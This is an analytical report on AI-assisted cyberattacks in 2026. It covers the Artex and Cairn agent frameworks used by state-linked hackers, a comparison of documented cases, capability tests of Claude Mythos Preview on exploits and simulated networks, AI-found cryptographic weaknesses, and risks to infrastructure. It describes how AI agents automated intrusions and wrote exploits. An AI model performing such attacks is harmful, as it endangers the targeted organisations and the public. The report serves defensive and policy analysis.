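In the autumn of 2026, attackers repeatedly used a free program called Artex. It is a penetration-testing framework, meaning it attacks a system so that the owner can find and fix the weaknesses. The user connects any AI model and states a goal in words, and Artex coordinates a team of agents to pursue it. A Chinese security engineer released it in July. After attackers used it against South Korean and Japanese financial institutions, the engineer said in October that Artex was meant for research and stopped publishing the code. By then other developers had copied it, and at least one Chinese company now sells access to a version.

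The best-documented attack involved ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' IT. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports Microsoft's finding that attackers stole credentials from ConnectWise's backup service and used them to access its customers' Microsoft accounts. Microsoft blamed Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese government. Since September the group had broken into organisations in government, defence, energy and several other fields. Most of its attempts failed, but in several cases it went from choosing a target to having privileged access in under three hours.

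According to a summary by the website Bureau of AI, *Microsoft said Chinese and North Korean state hackers, including Salt Typhoon* (2026), attackers tried to sign in to the Microsoft 365 systems of more than 2,250 organisations, making 2,900 attempts a minute. That rate is less alarming than it sounds, because password-guessing programs could match it long before AI agents existed, and nearly 98 per cent of the activity hit accounts that were already locked. The 111,000 failed attempts on one day would take only about 38 minutes at that rate. If AI made a difference, it was more likely in deciding what to do after an attempt succeeded.

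Microsoft tied the campaign to Storm-0940 because internet addresses that ConnectWise had published matched ones from Microsoft's investigations. The match is useful evidence but not proof, because hackers can share or rent addresses. Microsoft may have more evidence that it hasn't published. A spokesperson for China's foreign ministry denied knowing about the attacks with Artex.

By late November Microsoft had linked six groups to Artex. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon, both Chinese, Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet, both North Korean, and Storm-0940 and Storm-3358. Microsoft found that the groups used Artex to speed up work they already did. Artex "does not introduce new attack techniques", as quoted in *Microsoft: China's Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex* (Greig, 2026). Investigators recognise it mainly by its behaviour.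 It sends many different requests in a short time and retries or moves on faster than a person could.

Google saw a similar program, called Cairn, in intrusions at American aerospace companies. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*, adds that Chinese and North Korean hackers were using AI to analyse stolen information, impersonate recruiters and spread through networks. Amazon reported that Chinese hackers had apparently used Cairn to find a zero-day while breaking into several Asian universities. If Amazon is right, AI found a new flaw during a real attack, which most earlier cases do not show.

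### The breaches of American agencies

On 1 December CISA confirmed that it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving Artex, Cairn and similar tools. The incidents affected federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). CISA would not say how many federal agencies were affected. It agreed with Microsoft that hackers using the tools have much the same tactics as before but can attack more organisations, faster and by more routes.

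Agencies that had disclosed breaches in the preceding weeks included the departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture, as well as the CIA, the FBI, the federal courts and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Officials have publicly connected AI to only some of these breaches.

The New York Times and Nextgov first made the connection on 24 November, reporting that attackers had allegedly used Artex against the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery. At that point officials saw no sign of a wider attack, according to *US Treasury hit with cyberattack hours after CIA breach* (Ancell, 2026). By 4 December they increasingly suspected that hackers linked to China were behind a series of breaches, the Times reported. *China-linked hackers suspected of ARTEX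 AI-assisted breaches of CIA platform* (Bureau of AI, 2026) lists the affected systems as an FBI crime database, the Department of Agriculture, and a platform the CIA and other agencies use to analyse public information.

That last system is unclassified. Nobody has said publicly that the hackers reached the CIA's secrets, though AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) could give that impression by referring to "sensitive networks". The severity of the breaches is still unclear. The Chinese embassy rejected the accusation, and EconoTimes' *Report Says Chinese-Linked Hackers Likely Targeted U.S. Government Networks* (2026) noted that the Times report could not be immediately verified. The case rests on officials' suspicions about both China and Artex. It is plausible given what Microsoft has found, but much less firmly established than the cases in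 which a company could read the attacker's instructions.

VandeHei and Allen (2026) interviewed more than 50 leaders in government, business and security for *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027* after outages in November that included a worldwide Microsoft failure, a halt to American flights and a fault at Chase bank. They reported that most of these malfunctions seemed to come from attempts to secure systems against future attacks rather than from actual attacks.

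### The main cases compared

In the table, "firm" means the source saw direct evidence, "probable" means a named organisation made the judgement on partial or unpublished evidence, and "suspected" means the claim is based on officials' accounts in the press.

| Case and source | Who did it | Was AI used? | What AI did, and what people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, 2025 (Anthropic) | One criminal, not named | Firm | AI broke in, sorted data and set ransoms; the criminal gave goals and methods | At least 17 organisations potentially affected |
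| Espionage, September 2025 (Anthropic) | Chinese state group: probable | Firm | AI did 80–90% of the tactical work; people chose targets and approved key steps | About 30 targets, a handful entered |
| Campaign in Vietnam, 2025 (Anthropic) | Chinese speaker; state link possible | Firm | AI advised and wrote code; a person directed the campaign | Telecoms and government databases apparently compromised |
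| Espionage in Europe, 2026 (Anthropic) | Russian intelligence: probable | Firm | AI ran phishing and rebuilt malware; people chose targets | Over 20 targets; email stolen from at least eight |
| Data theft, 2026 (Anthropic) | ShinyHunters affiliates: probable | Firm | AI did nearly all the work in one theft; people handled the extortion | About 200 customers of one provider lost data |
| Search for flaws, 2026 (Anthropic) | Chinese speakers; state link unclear | Firm | AI looked for flaws and scouted networks; people joined in the intrusions | About 50 targets, several entered |
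| Political hacking, 2026 (Anthropic) | One French speaker, not named | Firm | AI scouted, wrote attack code and checked findings; the activist directed it | 42 targets, at least 14 entered |
| ConnectWise, October 2026 (Greig) | Chinese state-aligned group: probable | Probable | AI agents automated the intrusions; the human share is unknown | Sign-in attempts at over 2,250 organisations |
| US agencies, late 2026 (Bureau of AI) | Hackers linked to China: suspected | Suspected | Unknown | Several systems breached; severity unclear |

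The evidence that AI was used is usually stronger than the evidence of who used it. A government can improve its defences without knowing who was responsible, but it needs to know before it can impose sanctions or retaliate.

### Which attacks needed AI?

Russian intelligence would have spied on Ukraine without AI, and Salt Typhoon had broken into at least nine American telecoms companies by 2024, well before Artex existed. AI saves groups like these labour and perhaps lets them attack more targets at once, but they would have attacked many of the same places anyway.

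AI also gives attackers routine help with phishing, translation and ordinary code, which can still do a lot of damage when thousands of people use it. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and 67.3 per cent of them (about 560) had used AI to make malware or other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The figure measures what people asked for, not whether their tools worked or whether they could have downloaded similar ones.

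The attacks that more plausibly depended on AI involve people with little skill or help. In 2025 Anthropic found someone in Britain selling ransomware kits for $400 to $1,200 who seemed unable to write the encryption or fix faults without Claude. The seller probably could not have entered this business without AI, but the kits may not have led to any additional victims, because criminals could already buy ransomware from others. The North Korean workers are a stronger example, because the country used to train such people for years and can now place workers who cannot write basic code alone.

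The strongest example among the intrusions is the French-speaking activist, who attacked dozens of organisations, processed tens of millions of records and built a working search engine in a few months. Probably few people could have done that alone in 2023. But nobody has published how skilled the activist was to begin with, and a talented programmer would have needed less help from AI than a novice.

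Anthropic concluded that none of the operations depended on "some entirely novel technique", although it also reported previously unknown flaws, including the one the activist used. Those flaws were probably new examples of familiar kinds, which the attackers exploited in familiar ways. Anthropic also warned against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, since a person had directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

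The company sensibly describes uplift in terms of speed, scale and depth, but it observed only attackers who had AI and had no comparison group. Its statement that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier is therefore an expert judgement rather than a measurement, though it may well be right.

### What the record misses

Each AI company sees only the use of its own models, as Anthropic acknowledged in 2025. An attacker who plans with one company's model and writes code with another's may look fairly innocent to both. Attackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers leave the developer no logs. Artex works with any model, so investigators can sometimes tell that Artex was used without learning which model controlled it.

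Stolen access makes this worse, because the activity appears to come from the legitimate customer. Governments also keep much of what they know classified.

The published cases are also a biased sample. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones and said they weren't typical misuse, so they probably make AI look more important to attackers than it usually is. But companies can publish only what they catch. Artex doesn't hide itself by default, so investigators are more likely to notice its careless users than its careful ones. Now that everyone is looking for attacks at machine speed, investigators might also mistake a burst of traffic from an ordinary script for AI.

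All of Anthropic's cyber cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models. The safeguards on the stronger models may work, or attackers may have found the weaker ones good enough. Either way, the record is little help in judging what hostile groups could do with unrestricted access to the strongest models.

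### How to tell whether AI has changed outcomes

Most of the striking figures in these cases measure effort, such as requests per minute or the share of work done by AI, rather than outcomes, such as the number of victims, the money and secrets lost, and the services interrupted. Effort and outcomes can change at different rates. In an invented example, a gang without AI attacks 50 organisations a year and gets into five, while with AI it attacks 1,000 and gets into 30. Its success rate falls from 10 to 3 per cent, but its victims increase sixfold. Storm-0940's many failures are therefore not reassuring.

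The total number of serious breaches would be better evidence, especially if it came from insurance claims or compulsory reports that don't depend on anyone recognising AI. When Horne spoke in November, experts had seen more flaws but no matching increase in attacks that exploited them. An early sign of a rise came at the end of that month, when incident response firms told Reuters that they had handled 30 to 100 per cent more breaches over the past month than a year earlier, as Greig reported. But one month is a short period, and frightened companies may be looking harder for intruders and calling for help sooner. If the rise continued for a year and also appeared in insurers' losses, it would be difficult to explain without AI.

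Researchers could also study what happens when a group loses access to an AI model. If an AI company closed a gang's accounts and the gang's attacks then fell sharply, while those of similar gangs did not, the AI had probably made a difference. If the gang's attacks continued as before, the result would be harder to interpret, because the gang might have switched to another model.

The most convincing evidence would be an attacker achieving something that people of similar skill and resources had never managed, such as a novice stopping a city's water supply. None of the cases above comes close. The intruders who claimed control of home car chargers came nearest to physical equipment, but there is no public evidence that they used that control.

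## What the strongest models can do against software and encryption

The attackers in these cases mostly used models weaker than the best available, so officials' alarm about the strongest models is based largely on tests. In these tests, a developer or government body gives a model a target and counts how often it succeeds. Some tests measure whether the model can find a flaw, some whether it can turn a known flaw into an exploit, and some whether it can carry out a whole attack across a network. A model can be much better at one of these tasks than at the others, which explains much of the disagreement about how much it would help in a real attack.

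### Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview

Experiments comparing Claude Mythos Preview with an earlier model show how much had changed in a couple of months. That makes them more informative than the zero-days Mythos Preview had found, which received most of the attention in April 2026. In one experiment, Anthropic asked the models to write working exploits for Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already fixed. Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control of the program another 29 times.

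The test left out the browser's sandbox, which stops a hijacked web page from reaching the rest of the computer, so each success was only part of what an attack on a real user would require. Anthropic also reported that Mythos Preview had got past such barriers outside this test by combining four flaws, but one example doesn't show how often this works.

Anthropic also ran its models on about 1,000 open-source projects, making one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 places where outside data enters the software. It graded the worst crash from each attempt on a scale of 1 to 5, where 5 means an attacker could control what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached grade 3 once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached grade 5 on ten fully patched programs. That is about one attempt in 700, but each attempt costs little and an attacker needs only one flaw in software the victim runs.

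Anthropic designed, ran and marked these tests itself, but it paid outside experts to check 198 of the model's reports of flaws. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89 per cent of cases. The curl developers had a much worse experience, perhaps partly because other AI tools had already searched their code so thoroughly.

The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend set by earlier models, but thought the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Gains in finding flaws are hard to measure because the count depends on how much computing time the tester buys and on who has already looked. If a new model finds 100 flaws in a program and an older one with the same budget finds 80 of them, the gain is only 20. Exploits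 are easier to compare because both models can start from the same flaw.

More than 100 security experts and executives were less impressed. They told the Trump administration in a letter that June that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. Many of them could compare the models because they regularly used rival and open-source ones for security work. But they were also asking the administration to lift restrictions on Anthropic's latest models, which gave them a reason to stress that similar tools were already available.

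### The AI Security Institute's exercises

Britain's AI Security Institute, which does not sell models, has also tested earlier models on the simulated company network that Mythos Preview took over in three of ten attempts. It counts how many of the 32 steps each model completes within a fixed token limit.

| Model | Allowance | Average steps completed, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 10 million tokens | 1.7 |
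| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million tokens | 9.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 100 million tokens | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 100 million tokens | 22 |

The amount of computing a model is allowed to use matters almost as much as the model itself. With ten times more computing, Opus 4.6 went from completing about 10 steps to 16 without any extra skill from its operator, so a test that allows little computing can badly understate what a patient attacker would achieve. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on separate, shorter expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

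A small improvement in a model's reliability at each step can look like a sudden leap in its ability to complete a long chain of steps. If all the steps were equally difficult, a model that got each step right 90 per cent of the time would complete all 32 steps about 3 times in 100. At 96 per cent it would finish 27 times in 100, and at 98 per cent 52 times.

Nobody was watching for intruders in the institute's exercise. If defenders had a 5 per cent chance of noticing and stopping each step, the same arithmetic shows that an intruder would get through all 32 only 19 per cent of the time, and a 30 per cent success rate would fall to about 6 per cent. The 30 per cent figure is itself uncertain, because three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent.

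The institute also tests models on a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system, which is closer to critical infrastructure. The best models released up to February 2026 averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and none got past three. Mythos Preview did not complete the attack in April either. It got stuck in the office network that leads to the plant, so the result is weak evidence of how it would have handled the controllers. Developers have since released stronger models, and the April result is a poor guide to what those can do.

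### The dispute over classified systems

At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command. On 23 June an unnamed American official told the Associated Press that the model had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

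In both accounts, the model found weaknesses in classified systems. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic and American agencies cooperated to test for them, so the exercise was apparently authorised. But the official's version could be true even if the model never entered any system. Warner was repeating what someone had told him, in a brief remark at a hearing on another subject, and may have compressed it.

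Nobody has published how many systems the testers tried, which version of the model they used, or how much people helped the model. It is unclear whether the testers gave it a login or the source code, and whether anyone was defending the systems.

These details could completely change what the result means. Agencies normally keep classified networks apart from the internet, so the testers presumably started from the inside, while a foreign hacker would first have to break in. Suppose the testers tried 20 systems, gave the model an ordinary employee's login to each, and found that in 18 of them it could soon read files the employee could not. Warner's description would be roughly fair, but the result would mostly be a warning about spies and stolen logins. If the model had started from outside with no access, the same description would refer to one of the worst security failures in American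 history. The first case seems much more likely, but even then, some of the government's most carefully protected systems would have flaws that a model can find quickly.

### How public-key encryption works

The flaws found in these tests are mostly mistakes in particular programs, which a patch can correct. A weakness in the mathematics of an encryption method affects every program that uses it, even those written without mistakes.

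Two computers that share a secret key can scramble their messages so that nobody else can read them. But if they have never been in contact before, they need a way to agree on a key while someone may be listening. Public-key cryptography solves this with pairs of linked keys. Anyone can scramble a message with a person's public key, but only the matching private key can unscramble it. The owner can also make a digital signature with the private key, which anyone can check with the public one. Websites use signatures to prove their identity, and software companies use them to prove that an update is genuine.

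In RSA, one of the two most common methods, the public key contains the product of two prime numbers. A toy version could use 3 × 11 = 33. To send the number 4, the sender cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The key's owner raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the original number. The owner worked out the 7 from the two primes, and anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can do the same. Real keys commonly use a product more than 600 digits long, which no published method can split on today's computers in a useful amount of time.

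Elliptic-curve cryptography, the other common method, starts with a fixed point G on a curve and a rule for adding points together. The private key is a whole number k. The public key is the point

Q = kG,

which means G added to itself k times. Computing Q is quick even when k is enormous, because one can keep doubling (2G, 4G, 8G and so on) and add up the results. Working back from Q to k is extremely slow. For a 256-bit curve such as P-256, which much of the internet uses, the best published attack on ordinary computers needs about 2¹²⁸ steps.

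Nobody has proved that either problem is hard. A proof would also settle P versus NP, a famous open question in computer science. Some people think AI may soon solve it, as Sabin (2026) noted in *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption*. Cryptographers trust these methods because many capable people have tried and failed to break them, but AI models can now make many more attempts.

A large quantum computer could solve both problems. Segal writes in *What the NSA’s Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means* that the usual assumption is that one might exist in five to ten years. NIST has approved replacements including ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both rely on problems about lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. An attacker has to find a particular nearby point, and there is no known fast way to do this on an ordinary or quantum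 computer.

Cryptographers also use the word "broken" in an unusual way. The table shows how long an attack would take on an imaginary machine that performs a billion billion steps per second.

| Steps needed | Time |
|---|---|
| 2¹²⁸ | About 11 trillion years |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | About 40,000 years |
| 2⁸⁰ | About 14 days |

If someone found an attack on P-256 that needed 2¹⁰⁰ steps, many cryptographers would call the curve broken, because the attack would be 268 million times faster than the designers intended any attack to be. Bank customers would not be in danger until further improvements brought the attack close to the last row.

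### Why data stolen now can be read later

An attacker can copy encrypted traffic today and store it until there is a way to decrypt it. The NSA, CISA and NIST warned in August 2023 that hostile actors "could" do this, according to NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2023). President Trump's executive order of June 2026 warned that foreign actors "may" already be doing it, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). By December the NSA was stating as fact that adversaries "are already collecting encrypted information". It did not publish its evidence, but the claim is easy to believe, since storage is cheap and intelligence agencies can wait.

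How much this matters depends on how long the information stays sensitive. Suppose an embassy switches to new encryption at the end of 2030, its reports stay sensitive for 20 years, and a rival learns to break the old encryption in 2040. Any report the rival copied between 2020 and 2030 would still be sensitive when it became readable. The switch would protect only what the embassy sent afterwards. A shopper's card number, by contrast, is usually worthless after a few years.

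Governments have usually given priority to replacing the methods that keep data secret over those used for signatures, because forging a signature in 2040 doesn't help an attacker who wanted to install a fake software update in 2030. But if someone can break signatures today, the danger is more direct, since they could make malicious software look like a genuine update.

### The December 2026 warnings

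On 30 November Anthropic published research in which unreleased Claude models found a new theoretical attack on the lattice mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Outside cryptographers concluded that it would need even more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. Anthropic agreed that its results had no practical consequences for now, but said they "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices" (quoted in Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

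Two days later the NSA urged owners, operators and suppliers of the government's most sensitive classified and military systems to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. In its announcement, reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the NSA said AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It did not identify the systems. It called the discoveries, together with the existing worry about quantum computers, "a significant threat". Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, publicly supported the guidance the same day. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

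The two announcements came so close together that some reporters connected them. Otto (2026) wrote in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the NSA's push followed Anthropic's lattice results. That would have been alarming, since the NSA was telling everyone to move to the methods those results concern.

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models over the previous few months. According to the statement, the weaknesses are in the mathematics and "have always existed". They are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies said they had promptly reported their findings to the American government. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

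Publicity is a poor explanation for the warnings about these discoveries, although sceptics often suspect AI companies of calling their models dangerous to advertise them. The American government confirmed that the discoveries affect cryptography in use, and British officials also confirmed that an undisclosed discovery exists. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had planned to take several years, are now moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, an expensive and disruptive change that companies would be unlikely to make for publicity.

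### Which methods are affected?

No official has named the weakened methods. The most detailed public guess comes from Filippo Valsorda, an engineer who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded from the NSA's technical guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The NSA had asked organisations to look for systems that use these curves, but accepted RSA and a larger curve, P-384, as stopgaps. It also accepted a widely available combination of old and new methods, although it had previously discouraged such combinations. This suggested to Valsorda that the agency was in a hurry.

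Valsorda also thought the discovery must be an attack that works on ordinary computers, because a better quantum method would not be much of a threat without a breakthrough in building quantum computers, and the NSA did not mention one.

This reading is plausible, but the NSA's list is weaker evidence for it than it appears. Matishak and Martin point out that none of the listed methods had been approved for national security systems. The NSA might have produced much the same list after a different discovery, by telling organisations to remove whatever was not approved. The sudden tolerance for combined methods is harder to explain that way, though it is better evidence of urgency than of a problem with a particular curve.

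Other evidence points in roughly the same direction. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, but cautioned that cryptographers use "broken" in a particular sense. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. His advice covers more than Valsorda's inference does, which may reflect inside knowledge about RSA or just caution, since RSA has to be replaced eventually anyway.

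NIST, which sets the civilian standards, has not settled the matter. Soghoian reports that on 3 December the agency said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and would soon publish a faster timetable for retiring the old ones, but named no methods.

Prince suggested that "post-AI" might be a better name for the new standards. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* defines them by their resistance to quantum computers, and their designers did not have AI researchers in mind. The standards help against the new discoveries because they use different mathematics. Another AI discovery could affect that mathematics too, so the NSA also wants systems to have "cryptographic agility", the ability to switch methods quickly. Combining old and new methods, as Valsorda recommends, gives similar protection because an attacker has to break both.

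### No immediate danger, but less time

The NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that the advances do not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Valsorda noticed that this wording does not rule out a threat that is immediate but not widespread, such as an attack so expensive that only a few organisations could afford it. British officials said there was "no immediate threat", and Anthropic and OpenAI said there was none to the public.

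*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) gives the clearest account of how far the companies had got. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the government that they had not cracked encryption, but now thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration reportedly asked them to pause this work. If the account is right, the discoveries belong near the middle of the table above, where an attack is much better than anyone expected but still needs too much computing power to be practical. But this is one journalist's account of private conversations, and "enough" could mean almost any amount.

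The public reaction went much further than the official statements. Elon Musk wrote that "older protocols are no longer secure", and the price of bitcoin fell, as Segal recounts. Several experts asked for calm. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, said people were reading too much into the advisories and called the move a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still wanted businesses to adopt the new methods quickly.

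At a conference in Amsterdam on 3 December, the IBM specialist Zygmunt Lozinski advised, "Don't panic. Build a plan. Execute the plan." The Straits Times' *'Don't panic'* (2026) reports that when a speaker there asked who had an emergency plan in case AI broke RSA or elliptic curves, nobody in the audience raised a hand. The audience had come to discuss post-quantum cryptography, so other organisations are probably no better prepared.

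| Organisation | What it plans or requires | Date |
|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | New purchases must resist quantum computers | From 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Move their own systems | First half of 2027 |
| Google | Complete its move | 2029 |
| US federal agencies | Replace methods for agreeing keys in the most important systems | 2030 |
| US federal agencies | Replace signatures in the most important systems | 2031 |
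| Britain's NCSC | Complete the highest-priority measures | 1 January 2031 |

Accounts differ on the final American deadline for moving to post-quantum cryptography. Matishak and Martin report that the June executive order gave agencies until 2035 to finish, while Otto says it moved the deadline from 2035 to 2030. Two days after Trump signed the order, Russell Vought, the White House budget director, instructed agencies to start carrying it out (Vought 2026, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). NIST's new timetable may bring some of these dates forward.

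The change may not cost much. Jean-Francois Bobier of Boston Consulting Group estimates the total at 2.5 to 5 per cent of one year's IT budget, spread over several years, or $2.5 million to $5 million for a company that spends $100 million a year on IT. Some cases are much harder, because certain equipment has built-in encryption that can't be replaced. The NSA warned that buying such equipment now could create "persistent vulnerabilities" and mean expensive hardware replacements later. Power companies and waterworks, which keep controllers for decades, have more reason to worry about this than most office-based businesses.

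Soghoian fears a rushed worldwide upgrade without the years of planning and testing that preceded the year 2000 computer problem, and notes that an update can itself take down important systems. That fear is reasonable after November's outages, many of which seem to have come from attempts to improve security. The risk of outages is a reason to start early with an inventory and tests, which is mostly what the agencies asked for.

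Even if encryption had a serious weakness, attackers might still prefer stolen passwords and unpatched software, which are far easier to exploit than the mathematics. Valsorda wants the new methods to take priority over other work in cryptography, but concedes that flaws that let an intruder run code remotely might matter more.

### Measuring the attacker's gain

For software, researchers would learn more from a controlled comparison than from another demonstration. They could recruit 60 teams of similar skill and give each a copy of the same unfamiliar network to attack, with defenders on duty. Twenty teams would work without AI, 20 with a freely available model and 20 with the strongest one. If 4, 10 and 12 teams reached the target, AI would make a large difference, but most of it would come from a model anyone can download. If the numbers were 4, 5 and 15, the strongest model would warrant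 special alarm. The time each team needed and how often defenders caught it would matter as much as the number of teams that succeeded.

The government could also clear up much of the dispute over classified systems without naming any of them. It would only need to say what access the model started with, how many systems it tried to enter, how many it entered and whether anyone was defending them.

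Outsiders do not know which encryption methods are affected or how much computing an attack takes. The companies could show this without revealing how the attack works. Mathematicians have long published practice problems, which are smaller versions of the problems that protect real traffic. If a company solved one far beyond the current record and stated how much computing it had used, outsiders could begin to estimate how much it would take to break a full-sized key. But rivals would also learn how much progress was possible, which may be one reason for the secrecy.

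The number of people exposed would also depend on whether an attacker has to pay the full cost again for every key. If each key cost $50 million to break, a few governments might use the attack against a handful of valuable targets. If $50 million of preparatory work let the attacker break each later key for $100, almost everyone who used the encryption method would be exposed.

How much AI helps attackers also depends on what they could already do. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses have always been there, and Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about them. The agency says it employs more mathematicians than anyone else in the United States. A foreign code-breaking agency might also have found them. If one had, AI would have added little to its abilities, and the discovery would mainly warn its targets.

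## Whether a cyberattack aided by AI could stop power, water or transport

An attacker who wants to cut off a city's electricity has to do much more than find a software flaw or break encryption. Hackers have caused a few such outages without much help from AI, and power returned within hours or days. AI could make these attacks more common or more damaging, but how much depends mostly on what an intruder still has to do after breaking in.

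### From the office network to the machinery

To disrupt a plant through its company's office network, attackers have to get into that network, reach the control network, learn how the plant works, get past its safety equipment, and keep the disruption going while engineers try to end it.

AI helps attackers most with the initial break-in. Reaching the control network is also largely ordinary computer work, such as mapping which machines connect to each other. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from agencies in seven countries, describes a plant's computers in levels, with sensors and valves at the bottom and business networks at the top. A well-run plant allows few connections between the business levels and the ones below. Mythos Preview got stuck on the business side of that boundary in Britain's tests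 in April, though newer models may get further.

Understanding the plant is harder. A control system may show an intruder thousands of signals with names like "P-117", which could refer to the main pump or a minor drain. AI may help more here than sceptics expect, because a model can read stolen manuals and diagrams quickly. But old plants often differ from their diagrams, and attackers who want a particular physical effect usually want to rehearse it. The makers of Stuxnet, the malware that damaged about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, reportedly tested it on real centrifuges first.

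Plants also have safety equipment that shuts a process down if, for example, the pressure gets too high. Some of it is electronic and some is purely mechanical, like a relief valve held shut by a spring, which no hacker can reprogram. In 2017 intruders at a Saudi petrochemical plant reached the safety controllers, but their mistake made the plant shut down safely. Defeating such equipment takes people who know the industrial process as well as the software. But a safety shutdown still stops the plant, so the equipment protects a power station's turbine and the people nearby better than it protects the customers' supply.

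Keeping the disruption going may be the hardest part for attackers, because engineers can disconnect the computers, drive to the site and operate the equipment by hand. To cut off service for weeks, attackers would probably have to destroy something slow to replace, such as a large transformer, which manufacturers build to order and may take more than a year to deliver. AI could help attackers get back in after defenders remove them, but it has little effect on how strong the equipment is or how many spare parts are available.

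### What five stages do to the odds

Suppose an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of success at each stage, and success at one stage doesn't change the odds at the next. The figures in the table are invented.

| Chance of getting in and reaching the controls | Chance at each of the three later stages | Chance that the whole attack works |
|---|---|---|
| 50% each | 50% | 3.1% |
| 90% each | 50% | 10.1% |
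| 100% each | 50% | 12.5% |
| 50% each | 90% | 18.2% |

If AI raises the chance of getting in and reaching the controls to 90 per cent, the attack becomes about three times as likely to work. That is a serious increase, but the attack still fails nine times in ten because, as in the earlier waterworks example, the later stages limit what better hacking can achieve. The last row shows why officials should pay close attention to any sign that AI helps attackers with the plant itself.

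The stages of a real attack are not independent, and this can change the answer a great deal. A utility with weak passwords probably also has weak network boundaries and few people who can run the plant by hand. Suppose half of all utilities are weak, giving the attacker a 90 per cent chance at every stage, and half are strong, giving a 10 per cent chance. The average at each stage is still 50 per cent, but an attack on a randomly chosen utility now works 29.5 per cent of the time instead of 3.1, almost entirely because of the weak ones. Raising the chance of getting in and reaching the controls to 90 per cent everywhere then adds only about 0.04 percentage points, because the chance was already that high at weak utilities and strong ones still usually stop the attack at a later stage.

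Patience also helps attackers, because an undetected intruder can try again after a failure. Two tries at each stage raise the chance of passing it from 50 per cent to 75, and the whole attack then succeeds 24 per cent of the time. But a fast AI attack may get through the office network easily and alert the defenders. If that lowers the chance at each later stage to 30 per cent, the whole attack succeeds only 2.2 per cent of the time, less often than a slow human team would.

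### What past attacks achieved

| Attack | Who lost service | For how long | How far the attackers got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | About 225,000 electricity customers | Up to 6 hours | Switched off substations through the operators' own control systems |
| Kyiv, December 2016 | Users of about a fifth of the city's electricity | About 1 hour | Switched off one large substation with malware made for grid equipment |
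| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | Drivers and airports, from a pipeline carrying about 45% of the US East Coast's fuel | About 5 days | Office network only |
| Lviv, January 2024 | More than 600 apartment buildings, which lost heating | Nearly 2 days | Tampered with heating controllers |
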